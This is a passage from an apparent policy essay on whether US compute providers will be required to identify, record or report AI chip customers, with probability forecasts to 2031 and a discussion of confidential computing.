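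Safeguards lasted when the business that held the data had its own reasons to follow them. Those that relied on officials' restraint, or on customers who did not know about a search, protected customers much less. Compute providers have at least one strong reason of their own to follow safeguards, because customers pay them to protect trade secrets. Egan and Heim describe "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible for a provider to look at a customer's data, so the provider cannot hand that data over to any official, for any purpose.

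Confidential computing protects the customer's data and models but not the account records, since the provider still knows who is paying and for how many chips. Anyone who wanted to monitor use would have an obvious reason to restrict confidential computing. If a government does restrict it for large customers, that will be an important warning that monitoring may follow.

### Predictions to the end of 2031

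The percentages below are judgments about the United States, and nobody could calculate them from a few precedents.

| Prediction | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| At least one lawful customer says publicly that a provider refused it or dropped it because of the ownership checks | 90% |
| If a TPP line for remote access still exists, it takes fewer than 223 of the leading AI chips to exceed it | 80% |
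| Federal law or regulation requires data centers in the United States to identify at least some customers | 60% |
| Providers have a general duty to record or report what large customers use their compute for | 50% |
| The government uses customer checks for a purpose other than export control, national security or hacking | 50% |
| Providers have a general duty to report suspicious customers or uses to the federal government | 35% |
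| Police outside export enforcement can routinely search a central file of compute customers | 15% |
| The government orders a provider to cut off an American protest or advocacy group | 3% |

The first two probabilities are high because neither prediction requires a new government decision. Sellers and data centers already have reasons to refuse awkward customers, and chips will almost certainly improve. BIS could make the second prediction wrong by raising the threshold as fast as chips improve, but it has little reason to.

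The middle four depend on Congress or an agency. The Commerce Department has already proposed, but not finalized, a rule requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers, so a domestic duty is more likely than not. A reporting duty is less likely because it would have to get around the Stored Communications Act, and cloud companies would probably fight it harder than a rule that lets them keep the records.

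These forecasts are not independent. A serious attack that investigators traced to rented chips would make all four more likely, as the September 11 attacks made customer identification rules more likely for banks. The estimate for a central file would rise most if a reporting duty came first, because the reports would have to be stored. It would fall close to zero if Congress banned such a file beforehand, as it did for guns.
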